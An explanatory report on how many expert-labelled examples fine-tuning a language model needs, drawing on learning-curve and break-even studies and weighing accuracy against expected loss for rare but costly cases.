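# Fine-tuning language models to expert judgement: how many labelled examples it takes, and the problem of rare cases

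## What fine-tuning to expert judgement involves

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller set of data for a particular task. When the task is one that specialists perform, such as deciding which medical scans need a second look or which news items matter to an investor, the training data are cases that specialists have judged, and the aim is for the model to judge new cases as they would. Specialists' time is expensive, so anyone planning such a project has to ask early on how many cases the specialists must label.

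Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained language model. A language model is a program that estimates which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next in a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions of them. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on that scale has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of professional knowledge before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning is much quicker because it starts from the pretrained weights. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et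 al., 2026), pretraining a large commercial model takes months, while a typical fine-tuning run takes minutes to hours.

An organisation might receive 100,000 reports a year and have experts screen each one to decide what should happen to it. Most reports are familiar kinds, but one in 1,000 is a serious type that the experts must not miss. The organisation wants a model to do the screening, and has to decide how many reports its experts should label to fine-tune it.

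### Instructions, answers or grades

The organisation could begin by having an expert write instructions for sorting the reports and putting them in the prompt, the text that a general model receives with each report. The expert can add a few solved cases, and the model will often continue the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, it changes no parameters, so the model is the same as before once the instructions are removed. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, recommends trying this before any training and notes that good prompts may be enough. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) describes the drawbacks of putting hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt. They run up against the maximum length of text a model can take in, they raise the cost of every call, and the model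 can overlook the relevant example among so many. Even so, the review finds that for extracting data from scientific papers, a large commercial model with a careful prompt is often simpler to use than a fine-tuned one.

In supervised fine-tuning the expert supplies answers. Each training example pairs an input, here a report, with the output that the expert considers correct, perhaps "escalate" and a sentence of explanation. The model assigns a probability to each token of the expert's answer, and training shifts the weights so that those probabilities rise. In the form that Roitman gives, training lowers this quantity:

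loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the report with any instructions, and the sum runs over the T tokens of the expert's answer, y₁ to y_T. The report's tokens do not count towards the loss, so the model is trained to give verdicts rather than to write reports.

Low-rank adaptation, a common shortcut, freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, Roitman counts about 131,000 trainable numbers at a typical setting, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. This saves memory and computing time but doesn't save the expert any time. Roitman also warns that supervised fine-tuning does not reliably teach a model to recognise when it doesn't know the answer. This is a serious gap for a screening system, which should send reports it is uncertain about to a person.

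In reinforcement learning, experts provide grades or a way of producing them. The method needs a reward function, which is a rule or model that scores each output, and training tries to raise that score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the cycle. The model produces several candidate answers to the same case, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Experts can't grade every candidate by hand, so they supply a substitute, such as an answer key, a rubric (a written list of grading criteria), or enough graded work to build a reward model, which is a trained or prompted model that predicts the score an expert would give.

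OpenAI's worked example combines two of these. The model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and an explanation. Half the score depends on whether the verdict matches the reference answer exactly. The other half comes from a second model, which grades the explanation between 0 and 1 against written criteria and a few sample gradings.

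Under OpenAI's conditions for using the method, qualified experts who work independently, with the same information as the model, should reach the same answers. The model must also get some answers right before training, because training reinforces its better attempts and has nothing to reinforce if they all fail. Unusual cases would probably fail this second condition more often than routine ones.

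Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes how a team at the investment firm Bridgewater compared prompting with fine-tuning on six of the firm's screening tasks, such as deciding whether an article would interest a senior investor. Leading commercial models averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by the firm's experts raised them to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. The team then used reinforcement learning to train an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on labels that experts had partly rechecked. It reached 84.7%. The team's explanation is that a prompt can convey only the part of a judgement that an expert manages to put into words. The result deserves some caution because Thinking Machines sells the training service the team used, and the commercial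 models now have successors. Still, it is a direct test on real specialist work, and such tests are uncommon.

OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and is winding it down. Organisations can still fine-tune open-weight models, using the same methods.

### Labels, case types and the long tail

An expert label is a specialist's answer, verdict or grade for one case. An example is a case with its label, whether used for training or testing. Comparing data sets by their number of examples can mislead. *SFT-TA* (2025), a project on finding themes in interview transcripts, built its training set from ten themes written by people, using language models to paraphrase each into thirty variants. That set can be counted as 300 examples or as ten pieces of expert work.

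A case type is a group of cases that call for the same piece of knowledge or judgement. Its prevalence is the share of all incoming cases that belong to it, so the serious type in the screening example has a prevalence of one in 1,000. Somebody has to decide where one type ends and the next begins. The serious reports are a single type if an expert can recognise them all by the same signs, but if they come in several forms with quite different signs, each form is a separate, rarer type.

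Most specialist work has many such rare types, which together account for a sizeable share of cases and are known as the long tail. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a theoretical machine learning paper, treats the shortage of data on rare and atypical instances as the main obstacle to an accurate model, ahead of label errors.

The text used in pretraining has a long tail too. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a distribution in which a small fraction of facts appear very often and most appear rarely. What is rare in that text may not be what is rare in an organisation's caseload. Textbooks may cover at length a disease that a clinic sees once in ten years, while a form of misconduct peculiar to one industry may barely appear in public text. Both are rare among the incoming cases, but the model starts with a good deal of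 knowledge about the disease and almost none about the misconduct.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, turn this difference in starting points into a quantity. Their "prior barrier" compares how strongly the pretrained model supports the right concept with how strongly it supports the best-supported wrong one:

B = log (support for the strongest competitor / support for the right concept)

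The right concept starts at least level with its rivals when B is zero or less, but when B is positive, the training examples must first make up the deficit. In the analysis, the number of examples sufficient to do this rises in proportion to B and falls as each example better distinguishes the right concept from its rivals. This is a theoretical bound under simplifying assumptions, so it should not be used to set a labelling budget, but it gives a reason why two equally common case types can need different numbers of labels.

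### When two experts disagree

Labels are useful as a target only to the extent that experts agree on them, and the percentage of cases on which two experts agree is a poor measure. If both mark nearly everything as routine, they will agree most of the time whatever they think of the difficult reports. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share that chance alone would produce if each expert kept the same overall proportions of verdicts. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose two experts sort the same 100 reports:

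| | Expert B: escalate | Expert B: routine |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: escalate | 40 | 10 |
| Expert A: routine | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 reports, so pₒ is 0.80. Each escalates half of the reports, so by chance both would escalate a quarter and both would pass a quarter, which makes pₑ 0.50. Kappa is then 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.60. People generally call a kappa of 0.6 or higher substantial agreement, according to *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a study in which raters classified cells from tumours.

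Now suppose that reports worth escalating are scarcer. Both experts escalate 5 of the 100, both pass 75, and each escalates 10 that the other passes. They still agree on 80, but each now escalates only 15%, so chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to about 0.22. The lower kappa reflects real disagreement about escalation, since the experts agree on only 5 of the 25 reports that at least one of them would escalate. Because kappa depends on prevalence, a single value from a mixed sample can be a very poor measure of how well experts agree on a rare type.

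### Three different counts of examples

People who ask how many examples they need may mean any of three quantities, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing them.

One question is how many labelled examples a model needs to learn a task on average. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) defines data efficiency as the number of labelled examples a model needs to reach a desired level of performance. It rescales accuracy so that 0 is the model's score before fine-tuning and 1 is the human level, or the best observed score if that is higher, then plots this score against the size of the training set to give a learning curve. Accuracy weighs every test case equally, so a type of case that occurs once in 1,000 barely affects it. The organisation's curve could flatten out near the top while the model still missed the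 serious reports.

The sample must also be large enough to include every important case type, preferably more than once. When experts label reports as they arrive, the number needed for this depends on how common each type is and on luck, not on the quality of the model. A stronger pretrained model may need fewer serious reports to learn from, but those reports will be just as rare in the sample.

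The last is the number of examples needed to show that the model is reliable. These examples must stay out of training, because a model can do well on cases it has trained on without learning anything that applies to new ones. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* tells developers to set such data aside before training begins and to keep it as varied as the training data. An organisation that must not miss the serious type needs serious reports in the test set, in addition to any it used for training. A model may handle the serious type reliably even when nobody has enough labelled cases to show it.

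### Dozens or thousands

The case for small sets rests mostly on the hypothesis that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a little instruction data to bring it out. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the best-known example, LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), which was based on this hypothesis and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs. Practical advice often favours small sets too. OpenAI has seen improvements with 50 to 100 examples, and suggests that developers who see no improvement with 50 good ones should rethink the task before collecting more.

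Across 30 specialised tasks, Je and Raffel found that models reached human level with a few dozen examples on some tasks but needed thousands on others. A model's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how many examples a task would need.

These findings are compatible. LIMA was about getting a model to answer general requests well, and a model trained on most of the public web has already learned from many good answers to them. An organisation's own standard for what counts as serious, however, may never have been written down. A few dozen examples may well be enough if fine-tuning only has to draw on knowledge the model already has, but there is much less reason to expect that if it has to supply the knowledge. Nearly all the evidence on either side concerns average performance, so it doesn't show how many labels it takes to catch the kind of report that occurs once in 1,000.

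## How many labelled examples fine-tuning takes on ordinary cases

Published counts of the labels needed for ordinary cases range from about 30 to several thousand. The studies cover different tasks and use different criteria for how many labels are enough. Some researchers stop counting when the fine-tuned model outperforms a general one, others when extra labels no longer help much. A model can meet either criterion and still make far more mistakes than an expert would.

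### Learning curves for thirty tasks

Je and Raffel provide the broadest set of learning curves. Their 30 tasks include spotting drug side effects in medical case reports, finding the sentences in which a court overrules an earlier decision, and sorting bank customers' queries into 77 kinds, as well as logic puzzles and reading tests from standard benchmarks. Nearly all the tasks call for a single short answer. For each task, they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, on random samples of 50 to 5,000 examples. They then tested every fine-tuned model on up to 5,000 other cases.

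| Training examples | Median accuracy across tasks | Average gain over no training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | |
| 50 | 67% | 16 points |
| 100 | 70% | 18 points |
| 200 | 78% | 23 points |
| 500 | 82% | 32 points |
| 1,000 | 87% | 36 points |
| 2,500 | 92% | 40 points |
| 5,000 | 94% | 41 points |

The first 500 examples produced 78% of the gain that 5,000 produced. Most tasks levelled off between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, and increasing to 10,000 added almost nothing. The paper labels the figures in the last column as accuracy, but they only make sense as gains, because its results for the individual tasks average 49% before training and 91% at best.

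Results on individual tasks can differ widely from this average. On puzzles about the order of events, the model's accuracy rose from 25% to 100%, and most of the rise came from the smallest training sets. On judging whether an argument is logically valid, accuracy began at 48%, no better than chance, and eventually reached 99%, but the model needed far more examples before accuracy rose sharply. A developer who followed OpenAI's advice to rethink a task that shows no improvement after 50 good examples might have given up on this one too early.

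To compare tasks by a single number, Je and Raffel use the area under the learning curve, or AUC:

AUC = (1/N) × Σ f(n), with n running from 0 to N = 5,000

Here f(n) is accuracy after training on n examples, on their scale from 0 (before training) to 1 (the ceiling set by people or by the best observed score). An AUC near 1 means that a few examples produce nearly all of the gain. In the experiments, Je and Raffel put the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, so going from 50 to 100 examples counts as much as going from 2,500 to 5,000. This suits curves that change most when there are few examples. The formula as written would instead weight every number of examples equally, so those above 2,500 would get half the weight.

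The measured AUCs run from 0.165 to 0.770. A low AUC doesn't always matter, because the model may have little left to learn. The lowest is for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, where the model starts at 85% and the ceiling is 90%, so the AUC reflects only how slowly it gained the last five points. The logic task has an AUC of 0.245, but the model's slow improvement there covers half the scale. A project manager would want to know about the slow learning on the logic task and could probably ignore it on BoolQ.

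### Predicting the curve from 32 labels

Measuring a learning curve takes thousands of labels, which a planner wants to avoid collecting. Je and Raffel therefore looked for a quantity that would predict the AUC and that they could measure on a handful of examples.

Their predictor uses gradients. For each labelled example, the training algorithm computes which direction to shift the weights to make the right answer more probable. The cosine similarity of two such directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. When most examples shift the weights in similar directions, what the model learns from one should help it with the others, so a few examples should be enough. The model may have to learn more of the cases separately if the directions differ.

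To apply this, a team runs the model over up to 2,500 unlabelled cases and picks out the 10% on which it is least confident. Experts label 32 of those, drawn at random. The team computes a gradient for each, compares all 496 pairs and takes the median similarity, which Je and Raffel call CoS-Low. Choosing low-confidence cases matters, since gradients from ordinary random examples predicted the AUC much less well. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted value is:

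AUC = 0.310 + 0.545 × CoS-Low

The last step turns the AUC into a number of examples. Je and Raffel assume that the curve has the form f = x^((1 − AUC)/AUC), where x is the logarithm of the number of examples divided by the logarithm of 5,000. Solving for the number of examples n that reaches a target y gives:

n = 5,000^(y^(AUC/(1 − AUC)))

Suppose the 32 labels give a CoS-Low of 0.35. The predicted AUC is then 0.50, the inner exponent is 1, and a target of 0.9 requires 5,000^0.9, or about 2,130 examples. With an ordinary scale for the data, the same AUC would have implied 4,500. A target of 0.8 requires about 910. The target is a share of the possible improvement rather than an accuracy. For example, RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in China, has a measured AUC of 0.50. The model starts at 50% there and the ceiling is 85%, so a target of 0.9 means an accuracy of 81.5%.

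For the same target, an AUC of 0.77 would require about 400 examples and an AUC of 0.30 about 3,430. The prediction is off by 0.086 on average. Around an AUC of 0.50, an error of that size means the estimate could fall anywhere from about 1,540 to 2,710 examples. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish a task that needs hundreds of labels from one that needs thousands, but not to set the number of labels in a contract with the labellers.

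Je and Raffel also compared how many extra labels and training runs each way of planning would require. For a target of 0.9, labelling 5,000 examples at once produced about 2,600 more labels than necessary. Using their predictor produced about 700 too many and took one extra training run on average. Labelling in steps, and retraining after each step until the model was good enough, produced no unnecessary labels but took five extra runs. Since a typical run lasts minutes to hours and experts are expensive, labelling in steps looks like the best choice for any organisation whose experts will remain available. The predictor is more useful for setting a budget beforehand.

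Applying the formula to a new model first requires measuring full learning curves on many tasks, because the formula's two coefficients differ between models (for Mistral 7B they are 0.357 and 0.797). The formula also assumes that the model gets close to its ceiling within 5,000 examples, which is not true of every task.

### Overtaking a general model

Organisations often only want to know how many labels they need before fine-tuning beats prompting a general model. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2025) looked for this break-even point on eight public data sets. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that are tiny by current standards, and compared them with larger models that they only prompted, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B.

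They put the break-even point at about 100 labels on average across the models. That average describes none of the eight tasks well. Taking the best model for each method, these are the numbers of labels at which fine-tuning caught up with prompting:

| Data set and task | Labels needed on average | Labels needed once variance counts |
|---|---|---|
| SNIPS: what a user's command asks for | 30 | 40 |
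| TREC: what kind of question it is | 30 | 50 |
| DBPedia: topic of a text | 40 | 40 |
| AG News: topic of a news item | 40 | 60 |
| MRPC: whether two sentences mean the same | 350 | 500 |
| CoLA: whether a sentence is grammatical | 350 | 700 |
| SST2: whether a review is favourable | 350 | 900 |
| BoolQ: yes/no question about a passage | 4,250 | 6,000 |

The four tasks with two categories (MRPC, CoLA, SST2 and BoolQ) needed at least 350 labels each, while the four with more categories needed 30 or 40. Pecher and colleagues found this to be the largest difference between kinds of task. BoolQ needed the most, probably because answering a question about a passage requires a level of understanding that BERT and RoBERTa mostly lack.

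The last column accounts for random variation between fine-tuning runs. Two runs with the same number of labels can score differently because they use different examples, present them in a different order or start from different random values. Pecher and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning experiment 100 times and set a stricter condition for break-even: the fine-tuned model's average score minus one standard deviation had to exceed the general model's average plus one standard deviation. Across all the comparisons, this typically doubled or tripled the number of labels needed, and in several of them fine-tuning never met the condition. On SNIPS, for example, fine-tuning needed 50 labels to overtake, on average, a general model with solved cases in its prompt, but it didn't meet the stricter condition even with all 15,000.

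An organisation usually labels one sample and trains on it, so its result depends on which examples that sample happens to include, and the stricter count is better for planning. This effect shrinks as training sets grow. When Je and Raffel repeated their training with different random samples, accuracy on a typical task varied by nearly three points at 50 examples and by about one at 5,000.

Break-even counts also go out of date because they depend on the general model in the comparison. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o mini, so a small fine-tuned model may need many more labels to match them. If the organisation also fine-tunes a stronger model, the count could rise or fall.

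Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *Lawma*, ran a similar comparison on work that takes some legal training. They built 260 tasks from two databases of US Supreme Court and Courts of Appeals decisions. Researchers had coded the decisions for details such as the issue in the case, whether the court reversed the decision under review, and whether the outcome was liberal or conservative. Their main model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 87% accuracy, compared with 78% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model they tested.

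The 87% model trained on all 260 tasks together, with roughly half a million labelled examples. The paper's finding that a few hundred examples are usually enough comes from a separate experiment on ten of the tasks. In it, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one task at a time, using 10 to 1,000 examples and five random samples for each size. With hundreds of examples, the fine-tuned model matched or beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on seven of the ten tasks, and accuracy was still rising with further examples.

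Claude was tested on only 100 cases per task, which leaves a standard error of about four points, so the crossing points are approximate. The prompt was not tuned, which probably makes fine-tuning look a little better than it is. A few hundred labels were enough to overtake a general model on most of these tasks, but half a million did not bring the main model up to the level of human coders on one version of the question whether an outcome was liberal or conservative. Two coders agreed on 94% of cases, while the model matched the recorded answer on 80.5%.

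Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that a research assistant can label dozens of court opinions an hour. Many legal scholars can pay for hundreds of labels, but few can pay for many thousands, so the number of labels a model needs determines whether their project is feasible.

### Where extra labels stop helping

In *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Named Entity Recognition*, Majdik, Graham and colleagues (2024) measured how many labelled examples it took before adding more began to help less. Named entity recognition means marking the names in a text and saying what each refers to. Here, the names were those of people and organisations in medical researchers' conflict-of-interest statements. General models did badly at first because the statements abbreviate authors' names to initials and many drug companies are named after their founders.

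Two people labelled the names in 490 statements. The team set aside 147 statements for testing and drew 2,500 overlapping training sets of 5 to 1,031 sentences from the rest. They fine-tuned four small language models on these sets and scored them by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the names and seldom marks anything else. The best model reached 0.96. Returns began to diminish at 439 to 527 sentences, depending on the model. The team estimated that labelling 450 sentences takes an annotator between 74 minutes and a little under four hours.

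That is very little work, but the task was a favourable one. The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on what was a person and what was an organisation (Cohen's kappa was 0.989), and both are common in pretraining text. Majdik and colleagues warn that names of genes, symptoms or chemicals may take more examples. The exact location of the bend is also somewhat uncertain. Their statistical model joins two straight lines at a single point, so it would produce a bend even if returns diminished gradually, and none of their training sets was much larger than 1,000 sentences.

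They also found that, of 93 papers that used human-labelled data for this kind of task, only three justified the size of the training set, each by citing the size of an earlier one. Among the papers that counted sentences, the sizes ranged from 100 to 360,938.

On harder extraction tasks, performance can take many more examples to level off. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, had models read two accounts of the same subject, such as two reviews of one scientific paper, and list every point the accounts agree on, every point they conflict on, and every point only one of them mentions. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B, an open-weight model, on increasingly large shares of their 16,916 training pairs.

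Training on a quarter of the set, about 4,230 pairs, produced roughly nine-tenths of the full set's gain on agreements and conflicts. F1 for conflicts rose from 18.5% without training to 47.9% with a quarter of the data and 50.8% with all of it. The other three-quarters of the labels seem to have added little for this model and this kind of label. Labelling 4,230 pairs would still be a huge job for experts, since each pair contains many separate passages to find. Other language models, not experts, produced the labels here, and people checked a sample.

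The curve also flattened at an F1 of 51%, so more labels of the same kind will not help this model much. Few organisations would accept that score, because the fine-tuned model still misses a large share of the conflicts or reports conflicts that do not exist. It may need a different kind of label, or the organisation may need a different model.

### Bringing out an ability or teaching one

Different performance targets explain only part of the range from 30 labels to several thousand. Much of the rest probably depends on whether fine-tuning only has to bring out an ability the pretrained model already has or must teach it something new.

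In some of Je and Raffel's tasks, fine-tuning seems to have brought out an ability the model already had. On RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another, Llama 3.1 8B scored 26% before fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing, and 88% after. A model that scores below chance is usually giving its answers in the wrong form, and Je and Raffel counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. Fifty examples can easily teach a model the expected form, so learning it may account for a good part of the early jump in many of the curves.

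Pecher and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned larger models that had already been trained to follow instructions. With 10 labelled examples, these models scored nearly as well as they did with the full data sets. Some of the data sets may have been part of the models' earlier training, in which case the models had already been trained on the task before they were given the 10 examples.

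Hossain and Karmaker's results allow a more direct check. Qwen-3-8B had an F1 of 75% when it was given two passages and had to decide whether they conflicted, but only 18.5% when it had to find the conflicting passages in the full texts. The model could mostly recognise a conflict but was failing at the search. Fine-tuning raised the score for the full task to 51%, presumably by building on an ability the model already had, although it may also have taught the model something about searching.

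*LIMA* (2023) turned this idea into a general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, so the later training that makes it a helpful assistant mainly has to teach it which style and format to use. LIMA's 1,000 examples therefore pair varied prompts with answers that all follow the style of a helpful assistant. The answers come mostly from online question-and-answer forums or from people who wrote them for the purpose.

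The hypothesis has long been disputed, partly because nobody had defined its terms precisely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters cite different kinds of evidence. Some, such as LIMA and Ye and colleagues (2025), show that a few examples can adapt a model to complex tasks. Others show that it is enough to change a few parameters, or to write a good prompt and change none. It isn't obvious that these results all support the same claim. Critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), have also taken advantage of the vague terms. The 2026 paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

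The vagueness matters because "ability" can be stretched to cover any result. On the logic task, Llama 3.1 8B went from chance accuracy to 99% after training on many examples. A supporter of the hypothesis can say that the ability must have been latent in the model, since a few thousand examples could hardly have created it. A critic can reply that if an ability takes thousands of examples to appear, the model doesn't yet have it in any sense that helps someone paying for labels. The critic's reading is more useful for setting a labelling budget. The hypothesis may describe fairly what pretraining does, but it doesn't justify assuming that 1,000 examples will be enough for a given task.

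On Je and Raffel's tasks, 1,000 examples were often not enough. Average accuracy rose by another five points between 1,000 and 5,000 examples. For a model that gets 87% right, a gain of that size removes more than a third of its errors.

Teaching facts seems to be slower still. MedMCQA consists of medical entrance exam questions on some 2,400 topics. Fine-tuning on up to 5,000 of them raised the model's score from 42% to 79%, compared with 90% for people, and Je and Raffel report that the gap remained with 10,000 questions. This would be expected if each question requires a separate piece of knowledge. An example about one disease teaches the model how to answer exam questions in general, but little about other diseases. The prior barrier of Wang and colleagues is consistent with this, since it implies that a model needs more examples the further it starts from the right concept.

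Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on decisions of the Courts of Appeals and tested it on the Supreme Court tasks. Its accuracy there rose by up to 18.8 points without any Supreme Court labels, so general practice at coding legal opinions evidently carries over from one court to another. With further training on the appeals cases, though, the gain shrank to 11.3 points. The resulting model scored 51.6% on the Supreme Court tasks, compared with 82.4% for the model trained on labels from both courts. Most of that 31-point difference probably comes from features specific to the Supreme Court tasks, which the model could learn only from labels for those tasks.

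An organisation with 100,000 reports to screen is likely to need both everyday categories and specialised ones. For categories that any educated reader would recognise, such as complaints, invoices and requests for information, a few dozen to a few hundred labels may be enough. If experts escalate reports by a standard they developed in-house, it would be safer to plan for a few thousand labels and to train on increasing numbers of them along the way, so that labelling can stop once performance levels off. An early plateau is not enough reason to stop, because performance on some tasks stays flat for a while before it improves.

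### What the curves miss

Rare cases have little effect on these learning curves, which mostly track average performance on a random sample. Suppose one report in 1,000 is serious, and the screening model gets every routine report right but misses every serious one. Its accuracy is 99.9%, and learning to catch every serious report would raise it by only a tenth of a point. In Je and Raffel's experiments, drawing a different random sample of 5,000 training examples typically changed accuracy by about a full point, so a gain of a tenth of a point would be too small to detect amid that variation. Their largest test sets had 5,000 cases, which at this rate would include about five serious reports.

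In one of the legal tasks, which uses a variable named COMMENT, only about one in 770 court opinions has a different answer from the rest. The main model of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored 100.0% on the natural mix of cases. When they discarded enough of the usual cases that these no longer outnumbered the unusual ones, the score fell to 91.7%. Since the model made almost no mistakes on the usual cases, this suggests it got about one in six of the unusual ones wrong. That figure is uncertain because the test set draws on fewer than 5,000 court cases, so it probably contains no more than six unusual ones, and the model may have made only a single mistake on them.

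## What rare cases are worth and how well models handle them

A screening model can learn to catch every serious report with almost no change in its accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide to what that improvement is worth. A better guide is expected loss, the average cost per case of the model's errors:

expected loss = Σ pₖ × eₖ × cₖ

The sum runs over all case types k, where pₖ is the type's prevalence, eₖ is the share of its cases that the model gets wrong, and cₖ is the cost of one such error.

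### The cost of a missed report

In the screening example, one report in 1,000 is serious and the rest are routine. Suppose a wrong verdict on a routine report counts as a loss of 1, perhaps for the expert time it wastes, and a missed serious report counts as a loss of 500. A model that got every report wrong would have an average loss per report of 1.499, with 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 from routine reports and 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 from serious ones. Serious reports therefore account for about a third of the possible loss (0.5 / 1.499), although they make up only a thousandth of the reports.

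Two models could make opposite mistakes. Model A treats every report as routine, while model B catches every serious report but also escalates a tenth of the routine ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on routine reports | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy on serious reports | 0% | 100% |
| Average over all reports | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| Average over the two types | 50% | 95% |
| Expected loss per report | 0.50 | 0.10 |

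Judged by overall accuracy, model A is the better choice, but its mistakes would cost 50,000 units over a year's 100,000 reports, compared with about 10,000 for model B. Badhe and colleagues describe the same problem in medical imaging, where a system with high overall accuracy can consistently miss a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer. Researchers in that field call the problem hidden stratification.

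Averaging accuracy over case types instead of cases reveals model A's failure. The evaluator calculates accuracy for each type and takes the plain mean, so the serious type counts as much as the routine one. But equal weights are right only if prevalence times loss per error is the same for every type. Here the serious type gets half the weight but accounts for a third of the loss at stake. If the organisation divided its reports into 100 types, the serious type would get 1% of the weight, the same as an unimportant type.

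Expected loss avoids this, but someone has to decide how large a loss each kind of error is, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If missing a serious report counted as a loss of 100 units, serious reports would account for 9% of the loss at stake, and at 5,000 units they would account for 83%. Experts may find it hard to name a figure in the abstract, but they can probably say whether they would rather read 100 extra routine reports or miss one serious one, which amounts to the same question.

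The formula also gives the value of improvements. If more labels cut the model's miss rate on serious reports from 50% to 10%, they save 0.001 × 0.4 × 500 = 0.2 units per report. Saving as much on routine reports would require the model's error rate on them to fall by 20 percentage points, which is impossible if it already gets 95% of them right.

### Rare cases that matter and rare cases that don't

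Many rare cases are trivial. Reports submitted on an obsolete form may be as rare as serious ones, but if misfiling one causes a loss of 1 unit, the whole type accounts for less than a tenth of a percent of the loss at stake. If one type is ten times rarer than another, each of its errors must cause at least ten times the loss for it to matter as much. A type that appears once in 100,000 reports would matter as much as the serious type only if each miss caused a loss of 50,000 units.

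Types that hardly matter individually can matter together. If 200 types each account for one in 1,000 reports, they make up a fifth of all reports, and even at routine costs they carry about 13% of the loss at stake. There are thousands of rare diseases, for example, and according to *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), they affect 400 million people altogether.

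In automated driving, rarer mistakes can be so much more harmful that they account for most of the total harm. Suppose a car brakes needlessly once every 1,000 kilometres, doing 1 unit of harm each time. Once every 10 million kilometres, it meets a situation in which a mistake kills someone, which counts as 1 million units. The deadly situation is 10,000 times rarer than the needless braking, but a mistake in it does a million times as much harm. If the car mishandles that situation every time, those mistakes account for 99% of the total harm.

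Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail*, call the resulting difficulty the "curse of rarity", borrowing the term from a 2022 paper on autonomous vehicles by Liu and Feng. A car seldom encounters any one unusual combination of circumstances, so developers have the fewest training examples for some of the situations where mistakes do the most harm. Human drivers get little practice at these situations either, but they can draw on what they know from outside driving. Someone who has never met a sofa on a motorway still knows that it is heavy and won't move.

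Pretraining might help a language model in the same way, since its training text covers far more than the task. How much it helps depends on how well the model has learned things that the text rarely mentions.

### Facts that are rare in the training text

Early evidence suggested that models are poor at recalling rare facts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many documents in the models' pretraining text were relevant to each of a set of general-knowledge questions. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

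Questions about obscure subjects don't seem to be harder in themselves. When people answered a similar set of questions with the background text in front of them, they did best on the ones with the fewest relevant documents. To test whether having more relevant documents in the training text makes a model more accurate, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions (about 30% of the training text), and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had had few, because the original model was already poor at those.

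The document counts are rough. When the team checked 300 of the documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. That would add noise to the relationship between document count and accuracy, but given the retraining result, the relationship is unlikely to be spurious.

Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with model size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, it rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, several million times as many as BLOOM-176B. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, so the estimate is rough. Retrieval, or looking up relevant text and adding it to the prompt, worked much better. With the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt, the models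 they tested no longer did worse on rare facts than on common ones. An ordinary search tool that supplied three paragraphs also raised accuracy, most of all on rare facts.

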